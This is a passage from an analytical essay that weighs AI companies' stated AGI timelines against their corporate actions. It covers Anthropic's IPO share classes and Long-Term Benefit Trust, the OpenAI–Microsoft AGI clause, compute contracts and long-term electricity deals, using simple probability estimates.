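The SEC will publish its correspondence with Anthropic about the offering in mid-December 2026 at the earliest, because it waits at least 20 business days after approving an offering. The letters may show whether the SEC asked for changes to the risk section, but they won't show what the founders would have written without lawyers. How Amodei talks once the restrictions around the offering have lapsed would be better evidence of that. If he goes back to giving probabilities of disaster, the lawyers more likely set the prospectus's tone, but if he keeps to the milder tone, the company's interests as a listed business become the better explanation.

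### What we can hold each company to

Amodei's two probabilities nearly determine a full probability distribution over arrival dates. If there is an even chance of arrival within three years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/3), or 90 percent, which matches the figure he gave. If there is an even chance within two years, as in his shorter hunch, the same formula gives 97 percent, so keeping his 90 percent figure requires late arrival to be more likely than a constant yearly chance implies. Either way, he is committed to roughly a 70 percent chance of a country of geniuses by the end of 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it takes until 2036 or later.

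He expects the economic effects to come later. If the revenue delay has a 45 percent chance of being one year, a 45 percent chance of being two, and a 10 percent chance of being five, the three-year version of his forecast implies about an even chance that trillions in revenue are arriving by early 2031. It would therefore be unfair to call Anthropic inconsistent just because it plans for that money to come late.

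Hassabis has given a range of dates without probabilities. If we assume he sees a 50 percent chance by the middle of that range, and again assume a constant yearly chance, the implied probability is also about 70 percent by the end of 2030. This estimate applies to DeepMind's decisions more than to Alphabet's, because Hassabis does not set Alphabet's budget.

| Company | Forecast to test against | Main limit |
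|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even chance by early 2028 to early 2029; about 70% by the end of 2030 | Revenue may lag by one to five years |
| Google DeepMind | Even chance by about spring 2029; Minimal AGI 65% likely before 2028 | Binds Alphabet only loosely |
| xAI | Very likely by the end of 2027 | Musk has already moved the date |
| Meta | Anywhere from about 2028 to after 2032 | Zuckerberg was describing other people's views |
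| OpenAI | No usable date for AGI | Its leaders disagree about whether the term means anything |
| Microsoft | No date from Nadella; most computer-based professional tasks automated by August 2027, from Suleyman | Suleyman's forecast applies to decisions he controls |

OpenAI's behavior is especially hard to check against its stated beliefs. Its president says the AGI era has begun, while its chief executive calls AGI irrelevant, so the company could defend almost any contract or pay plan as consistent with its beliefs. Its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a better test because it has a date and describes something an outsider could recognize.

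## Ownership, control and clauses about AGI

If a company's founders and investors expect it to build something of almost unlimited value and danger, they have good reason to put rules in its charter and contracts about who will get the profits, keep the technology and be in charge. Leaders who expected only a growing software business would see little point in such rules, which cost legal fees and worry investors. They would probably still keep control for themselves, because most founders like control whatever they expect. The best evidence is therefore a rule that takes effect only if AGI arrives, or one that takes power away from the people who wrote it.

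### OpenAI's cap on profits

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit to raise money and adopted a rule for AGI that limited investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI justified this "capped-profit" design by saying that it would create far more value than any existing company if it succeeded.

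The cap fits that belief well but is weak evidence that anyone held it. Founders who doubted AGI would lose nothing by promising to give up profits they never expected to make, and the promise would help them recruit idealistic researchers. In the schooling example, the signal works because schooling is harder for less able workers, whereas the cap costs founders who believe in AGI more than those who doubt it.

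In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but its claim on enormous profits is much weaker than it was under the caps.

Critics can fairly say that by removing the profit cap, OpenAI gave up its main rule for sharing the wealth from AGI. But the removal doesn't suggest that anyone had stopped expecting AGI, since an investor who was sure that profits would stay below the cap would not care whether the cap existed. The change also has ordinary financial explanations. Later investors had lower caps, which a successful software company might reach without AGI, and SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the conversion.

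### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained another rule for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it through the companies' public statements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

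Such a clause needs a test for AGI that two companies can apply in a dispute over billions of dollars, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is too vague for that. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is closer to a repayment condition than to a definition of AGI, because in effect Microsoft would keep its license until OpenAI could pay it and the other early investors in full. A very popular chatbot could meet the condition without matching people at most work, and a system that did match people might fail it if rivals sold equivalent systems cheaply.

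In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models, including their weights and the code that runs them, through 2032. So even before the clause disappeared, a verified declaration of AGI would no longer have taken away the most valuable part of Microsoft's license.

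On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they agreed to new terms. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The Decoder and Willison both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

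| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What Microsoft loses when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test | Commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023 | A profit test of about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Exclusivity, research methods and revenue payments |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

### What dropping the clause suggests

By dropping the clause, OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments early. Suppose it pays the same amount each year from April 2026 to the end of 2030. Under the formula for the ten-year contract, leaders with a median of 2 years to AGI would expect the clause to cancel about half of these payments, while leaders with a median of 20 years would expect it to cancel about 8 percent. The clause is therefore worth more than six times as much to a company with the shorter timeline, which should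 have been more reluctant to give it up.

Ending Microsoft's exclusivity immediately is also worth more to a company with long timelines. AGI would have ended the exclusivity anyway, so leaders who expected AGI within two years would give up less to end it now. The cap on total payments suggests shorter timelines, because it is worth most to a company that expects its revenue to grow extremely fast before 2030. The announcement does not give the size of the cap, so an outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

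OpenAI also had an urgent reason to settle. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement. OpenAI might have conceded a lot to avoid that dispute, whatever it expected to build by 2028. The clause was also less useful once OpenAI needed a panel's agreement to trigger it. The amendment is therefore only slight evidence that OpenAI's leaders had longer timelines than they claimed.

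In 2019 Microsoft accepted that AGI would end its rights under its deal with OpenAI, as a company might if it thought AGI was fanciful. By late 2025 it had secured rights to OpenAI's models that would continue after AGI. It may have come to take AGI more seriously, or it may have had more money at risk. Nadella's contempt for AGI declarations fits either explanation, because he could think a declaration meaningless and still worry that a court would enforce it.

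The amendment also made OpenAI's statements about reaching AGI weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. Under the October 2025 terms, declaring AGI would have started a formal process, with large sums depending on the result. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, his words had no such consequence.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock, which separate financial interest from control to an unusual degree. The table is based on the filing's cover and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

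| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
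| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' power depends very little on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. This implies that each founder owns about 1.4 percent, and the seven together about 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of this stake, and could give away 98 percent and still have a say over Class F. If all seven gave away 98 percent, they would control half the general vote with about 0.2 percent of the shares.

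New share issues do not dilute Class F. A majority of the founders decides how Class F votes, and if they can't form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Class F expires once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve founder control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Before the offering, outside investors who held preferred shares chose one of the seven directors. Under the new rules, the founders' vote normally decides that seat too.

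Founders who thought the next three years would decide humanity's future would certainly want to hold control during them, but many other founders want control too. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If a company that expected AGI soon would adopt such a structure with probability 0.9, and any other technology company with probability 15/31, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9. Seeing the structure would then raise an observer's probability that the company expects AGI soon from 50 to 65 percent. This increase is probably too large, since founders of companies as sought-after as Anthropic can demand more than most founders.

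Anthropic's gifts are also weak evidence of when it expects AGI, because a generous company might make them even if it thought AGI was 30 years away. Anthropic put the 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, into a fund for public benefit. Unlike OpenAI's cap, this costs the other shareholders a great deal even if AGI never arrives, so it is better evidence of generosity.

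### Who can overrule whom

The trust is more unusual than founder control, because founders who only wanted power would not have let outsiders choose most of the board. The trust can elect four of the seven directors, and if those four agreed, they could outvote the others and replace the chief executive. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

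Class F alone does not let the founders remove the trust's directors. But on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would give employees a formal version of a power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days.

This override protects Anthropic if the trustees misjudge a technology they don't work with, but not if the founders and staff, whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous.

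*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe, present from the start, that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without its consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, partly because the stakes would be higher. The trust would at first choose one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic did not tie this schedule to what its models could do, although money raised is a rough proxy for that.

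At least one rule depends on the technology. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written just before the prospectus appeared, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust's directors time to object. A company that expected to sell ordinary software would have little use for this rule. The rule is therefore better evidence than Class F that someone at Anthropic took powerful AI seriously, though it is weak evidence of when they expected powerful AI to arrive.

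Anthropic's use of the structure fits a belief in short timelines less well. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust lacked its promised majority for about five months. Anthropic and the trust may have been looking for a good candidate during a busy year, but people who think the decisive period is one to three years away should be in a hurry to fill such a seat.

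The choice of trustees is debatable too. Anthropic wants the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But the trust's main job is to pick directors, and people from outside AI may be harder for Anthropic's staff to influence.

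Anthropic has also planned for the distant future. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once Class F has expired, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. This slows down anyone who wants to take over the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic by then. But if Amodei is right about the next three years, most of the founders will presumably still be there when the important decisions are made. Anthropic seems to give up little by providing for their departure in case AI develops more slowly than he expects.

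### Founder control elsewhere

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He has controlled the company since long before it pursued superintelligence, so his control is not evidence of what he now expects. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public, with Anthropic, which divides its founders' power among seven people.

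Musk's forecast is the earliest of any of these leaders, yet xAI's structure has become more ordinary. It began as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. If Musk believes that AI will soon be smarter than any person, he seems to regard his own control as the necessary safeguard. But a founder without that belief would also want control, so we can't infer from xAI's structure whether Musk holds it.

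Founder control can also work against caution, because a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore shareholders who want more safety as easily as those who want more profit. The Jerusalem Post notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings.

Google DeepMind has no shares of its own through which to create a trust or a special vote. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. The lack of such a structure is poor evidence against Hassabis's sincerity because it reflects what Alphabet would allow. The founders' request counts slightly in his favor, although the head of any subsidiary might like more independence.

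### Selling shares to the public

Going public can suggest that a company is planning decades ahead, but it also raises a lot of money quickly. Fortune (2026) explained in June that a listing opens a company to the widest range of investors and lets early backers and employees sell their stakes more easily. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) said only that its confidential filing gave it "the option to go public". Its shares were trading less than six months later. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale.

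Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion at the time. Adding $117 billion brings the total to $248 billion, less than a third of the roughly $800 billion he counts in commitments for computing power. Anthropic therefore had a clear use for the money but did not need all of it that month.

Selling shares is expensive for owners who believe the price is far too low. At $83 each, $117 billion pays for about 1.4 billion shares, or roughly 8 percent of the company. Existing owners keep 92 percent, so they gain only if the new money makes the whole company at least 9 percent more valuable. If the leaders privately think Anthropic is worth $5 trillion without the money, the $117 billion must add about $435 billion, or $3.70 for every dollar raised. If they think it is worth $1 trillion, the money needs to add only $87 billion. That is less than the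 cash itself, so existing owners would gain even if the company left it in a bank.

Doubters should therefore have been eager to sell at the offer price, while believers should have sold only if they had an excellent use for the money. Believers in short timelines may well have had one. If Anthropic thinks it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI first, a dollar for computing power in 2026 could be worth far more to it than a dollar in 2030. Part of the deal fits this preference for money now. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and in exchange the financing that Anthropic could request from it later fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. However, most companies would accept certain money now in place of conditional money later.

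Other companies' behavior weakens the inference further. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI expansion, and KSL carried a report in October that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale. Neither parent company has committed to a date for AGI. When companies with such different forecasts all raise money on this scale, doing so is very weak evidence of what any one of them expects.

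The new owners might still change how Anthropic behaves. Most of them probably expect rising profits rather than a transformed world, and the prospectus warns them that the company's structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance. But they have almost no formal power to object, since the filing says that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

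The founders can outvote shareholders who dislike a costly delay for safety, but those shareholders can sell their shares, which could lower the price. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money to meet its commitments, and the founders cannot make anyone buy new shares. A lower price would also make raising money more expensive. Raising another $100 billion would take about 1.2 billion new shares at $83, but 2.5 billion at $40.

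## Long-term contracts for computing power

Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports what Amodei said at a New York Times conference in December 2025. He said that some rivals were "YOLOing", or betting recklessly, while Anthropic wanted to be able to pay for its computing power "even in the 10th percentile scenario", when revenue is lower than in nine out of ten cases. In February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying the biggest data centers it could get if a country of geniuses in a data center was one to three years away and would be worth trillions of dollars. Patel thought this caution would suit someone who expected such AI to take longer.

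### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, and a company has to reserve data centers one or two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at $10 billion a year in early 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by December 2026 and at ten times that, or $1 trillion, a year later. To be ready, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. But he said that even if revenue then reached $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. So Anthropic was buying enough computing power to support revenue of hundreds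 of billions of dollars, not trillions.

Fivefold growth would bring revenue to $50 billion and then $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. At that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion about ten months later. In those ten months Anthropic would owe about $860 billion and take in about $465 billion, leaving it $395 billion short even with no other expenses. That is more than three times what it expected to keep from its record share sale in November 2026, so Amodei is probably right that this would be fatal.

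His $800 billion example is weaker. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass $1 trillion within two months, and the company would be short by only about $14 billion. It would go bankrupt only if growth slowed sharply at that moment.

He has been partly right so far. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 47 percent higher than second-quarter revenue. At that pace, revenue will be running at about $120 billion a year by the end of December 2026, so the first year of tenfold growth will have happened. But another year at the same pace would bring it to about $560 billion, little more than half of what the trillion-dollar purchase required.

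### How sure a buyer would have to be

We can work out how confident Amodei would have needed to be to place the larger order. Suppose he could order either $1 trillion or $300 billion of computing power a year for five years. In the same interview, he modeled an AI company that earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends on computing. At that ratio, the extra $700 billion a year gains $350 billion in any year with enough demand and loses $700 billion in any year without it.

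If demand is there from the start, the larger order gains $1.75 trillion over five years. If demand comes a year late, it still gains $700 billion. If demand comes two years late, it loses $350 billion, and if demand never comes, it loses $3.5 trillion. The order is worthwhile when

chance of demand on time > loss if late / (gain if on time + loss if late)

This assumes that someone lends Anthropic enough to survive until demand arrives. If nobody does, any delay in demand bankrupts the company. Its owners then lose what it would have been worth if it had bought less computing power, but they don't have to pay the rest of the bill. The table gives the lowest chance of on-time demand that would justify the larger order.

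| If demand is not there at the start, it comes | Lenders cover the losses | Bankruptcy; company otherwise worth $1 trillion | Bankruptcy; company otherwise worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year late | Any chance | 36% | 74% |
| Two years late | 17% | 36% | 74% |
| Not within five years | 67% | 36% | 74% |

As Amodei pointed out, a one-year delay is as bad as permanent failure if it bankrupts the company. Someone who thinks the geniuses will come in 2028 if they don't come in 2027 should expect Anthropic to be worth a great deal in 2028, and so should be especially unwilling to risk bankruptcy. A doubter would also turn down the larger order, thinking the demand is unlikely to come at all. Anthropic's refusal to spend $1 trillion a year is therefore weak evidence about its timeline.

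Amodei's own forecasts also suggest that he should have refused. Suppose revenue could not reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 without the geniuses. They would then have had to arrive by the end of 2026, which has a probability of about 26 percent under the two-year version of his hunch. The revenue would also have had to follow within a year, which the earlier calculation of his revenue delay put at 45 percent. Multiplying these gives about 12 percent, far below the 36 percent needed to justify the order. He thinks revenue could reach trillions without the geniuses, so the true figure should be higher, but it would have to roughly triple.

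The bankruptcy argument also assumes that Anthropic could not resell computing power it didn't need. Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 interview *Dylan Patel* suggests that it could resell some. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. He said this price was starting to rise because anyone can now earn more than that by running a free Chinese model.

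To survive a one-year delay with $117 billion of new money, Anthropic would have to resell $700 billion of unneeded computing power for at least 83 percent of its cost. It might manage this if it alone had fallen behind, but if the whole industry were late, its rivals would be selling their spare computing power too.

### What remains of Patel's objection

Patel replied that he and Amodei might mean different things by "a country of geniuses." He said he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run an actual one, because the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research if established companies weren't ready to hire them. Amodei said that spending $1 trillion a year rather than $300 billion would bring some extra gain, but that a rival that spent that much might go bankrupt first.

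Figures from the August interview strengthen the objection. Dwarkesh and Dylan Patel supposed that a gigawatt of computing power could run about a million AI workers, each doing $100,000 of office work a year. That is $100 billion of work for $10 billion to $15 billion of computing. A trillion dollars a year would then pay for 67 million to 100 million workers, and Anthropic could cover the bill by finding paid work for 10 million of them. That many new workers would push wages down, and placing 10 million in a year would be hard. Still, this suggests that the geniuses arriving late is a greater danger than customers being slow to hire them.

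Amodei emphasized the opposite risk. His restraint therefore suggests that he is less sure of the date than he sounds, or that the AI systems he predicts would be less able to bring in enough revenue to cover their costs than the ones Patel describes. Either would be a modest reason to discount his forecast.

Patel also pointed out that even the slowest version of the forecast, three years, implied wanting $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei replied that the industry was on course for this. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would triple each year, reaching about 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, the 2029 amount would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which supports his claim, but the 2028 amount would cost only $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

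Dylan Patel estimates that the industry will build 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. The total by the end of 2028 is roughly the same as Amodei's. But yearly construction would then be growing by 40 percent rather than tripling, which makes 300 gigawatts in 2029 seem unachievable.

Patel noted that these figures were for the industry, not Anthropic. When Patel guessed that Anthropic might be spending $100 billion a year on computing by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said the numbers were too small but would not give others. Anthropic published some figures in its prospectus eight months later.

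### What Anthropic had promised to pay

The published totals differ mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | All cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for extra Google chips in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
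| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases in the November 10 version | EconoTimes |

The third total is from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments were only $54.6 billion at that time, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

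EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the largest total, $900.9 billion. About half of that, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not begun by September 30. Some of those leases might never begin, because they depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. But the total leaves out the extra Google chips, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including them would bring the total to slightly more than $1 trillion over 19 years.

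The contracts differ a great deal in length and in how easily Anthropic can leave them.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
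| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, in the first deal |
| Lessors of chips for Anthropic's own sites | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years | Not reported |

The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which make up 31 percent of the total, are take-or-pay commitments, meaning the buyer pays for what it reserved even if it doesn't use it. The share that Anthropic owes regardless of use is probably higher, since tenants normally owe rent even on empty buildings. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, about two-thirds of the $671.5 billion it counts for the company. The $671.5 billion excludes data center leases.

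A contract's headline figure can greatly overstate what the buyer has committed to pay. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion, or 8 percent of the total.

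### Whether it can pay

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of the company's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave at short notice. At the end of June, customers were contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic owes its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, which is more than four times its first-half revenue but only slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

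Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale then brought in about $117 billion more. If $451.6 billion of its commitments falls due by the end of 2030, as EconoTimes reports, its payments after the first year will average about $117 billion a year. On that schedule, Anthropic could pay its suppliers until about spring 2029 with no revenue, ignoring its other costs. It has therefore kept fairly close to the caution Amodei described.

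In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. To pay $117 billion a year at the same ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, or three times the third-quarter pace. A company that expected only a very successful software business might plan for that, so the commitments through 2030 don't require a belief in transformative AI.

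Anthropic seems to buy computing power in proportion to the revenue it already has. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold and its signed but unstarted leases grew more than sixfold. Revenue in the second quarter was running at more than four times its pace at the start of the year. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its computing needs before. This fits Amodei's remark to Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because it has too little computing power left for research. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

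The other half of the commitments, about $449 billion, falls due mostly between 2031 and 2045. Assuming the same constant yearly chance of transformative AI arriving as for the ten-year contract, leaders with a median estimate of 2 years would expect about 73 percent of the whole $900.9 billion to fall due after it arrives. Leaders with a median estimate of 20 years would expect about 20 percent. For leaders who expect transformative AI soon, these contracts are therefore mainly a bet that computing power will still be valuable after it arrives.

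### OpenAI's contracts

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of contracts for OpenAI, including $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. The public documents don't state whether OpenAI can cancel these three contracts. It can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion. The Oracle contract lasts five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*), so it averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026.

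By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI's contracts equal about 20 times its 2026 revenue. Anthropic's equal about 13 times, assuming its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third. OpenAI's leaders have committed more relative to revenue, even though they have given no usable date for AGI. Perhaps they believe in short timelines more firmly than they say. They may also have better rights to exit their contracts than Anthropic does, or be more willing to take risks.

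OpenAI's planned spending on computing power has changed repeatedly. In late 2025, Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. She cautions that the July figure includes infrastructure and the February one may not. If these changes reflected beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, OpenAI's leaders would have had to become much less confident over the winter that it would arrive soon, and then more confident by summer. Changes in revenue and in what partners would finance seem more likely explanations.

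Announced deals can also shrink without anyone breaking a contract. In 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, tied to data center construction. By early 2026, this had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). An auditor who had counted the letter as a commitment would have overstated the investment by $70 billion.

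A signed contract provides computing power only if the supplier can build the capacity. After raising $20 billion, Oracle said that its OpenAI contract was fully funded and that any reports to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle would probably have said this in any case, so the money it raised is better evidence than its statement.

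### Renting computing power to rivals

A company that believes computing power will soon decide who builds the most important technology in history should hesitate to rent it to a competitor. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person no later than the end of 2027. In May SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic a very large amount of capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, the data centers that xAI built to train Grok.

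Suppose a company would do this with probability 0.2 if it expected such AI within 19 months, and with probability 0.5 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so an observer who was 50 percent confident that Musk believes his forecast would drop to 29 percent. This is stronger evidence than most purchases provide, because SpaceX is giving up something a believer would want to keep.

The deal has other possible explanations. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a large, steady customer would have pleased investors. Dylan Patel expects companies slightly behind the leaders to rent out their computing power, because the leaders earn more from it and can pay more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also notes that either party can use the 90-day exit, so Musk could take the capacity back if he thought the decisive moment was near.

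Google can't easily do the same, since it has agreed to supply Anthropic until 2033. If Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive, Google will be supplying a rival for about four years afterward. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so it profits if either company succeeds. Hassabis also doesn't decide what Google's cloud business sells.

Microsoft declined to renew a contract for computing power rented from Oracle and has been switching that capacity off in recent months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). This seems odd given Suleyman's forecast that AI will automate most professional computer work by August 2027. Microsoft apparently did not have plenty of spare chips, since Sean reports that it told investors in October that some other rented capacity was arriving late. Oracle's price may have been too high, or its chips too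 old. Suleyman's forecast would be relevant only if he had a say in the decision.

### Electricity for twenty years

The longest contracts are for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner will restart. Meta signed a 20-year contract in 2025 for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. Amazon's agreement with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania runs until 2042, and Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from a reactor in Iowa. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements also have initial terms of 20 years, according to its prospectus as quoted by Global Data Center Hub.

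These companies' leaders have expressed very different views about AGI, but their power contracts are about equally long. Banks won't lend to the owner of a power plant without a buyer committed for decades, which explains the length well. Electricity is also easier to resell than old chips, since factories and households will want it whatever happens to AI. A 20-year power contract is therefore almost no evidence of when a company expects AGI.

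The date the power starts to flow is more useful evidence. Google has also agreed to buy electricity from small nuclear reactors that Kairos Power plans to finish by 2035, nine years from now. Someone whose median estimate for AI transforming the economy is 2 years would give a 96 percent chance that it has done so by then, compared with 27 percent for someone whose median is 20 years. Someone who expects the change soon might still want the power afterwards, but would care more about getting electricity in 2027.

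Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and the company has accepted fuel costs with no upper limit. On-site plants can avoid years of waiting for a grid connection, so Anthropic may have accepted the fuel risk to start sooner. A company that expected AGI in 2046 would have less reason to take that risk, unless it was already turning customers away for lack of capacity, as Anthropic says it has been.

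### Which terms separate the beliefs

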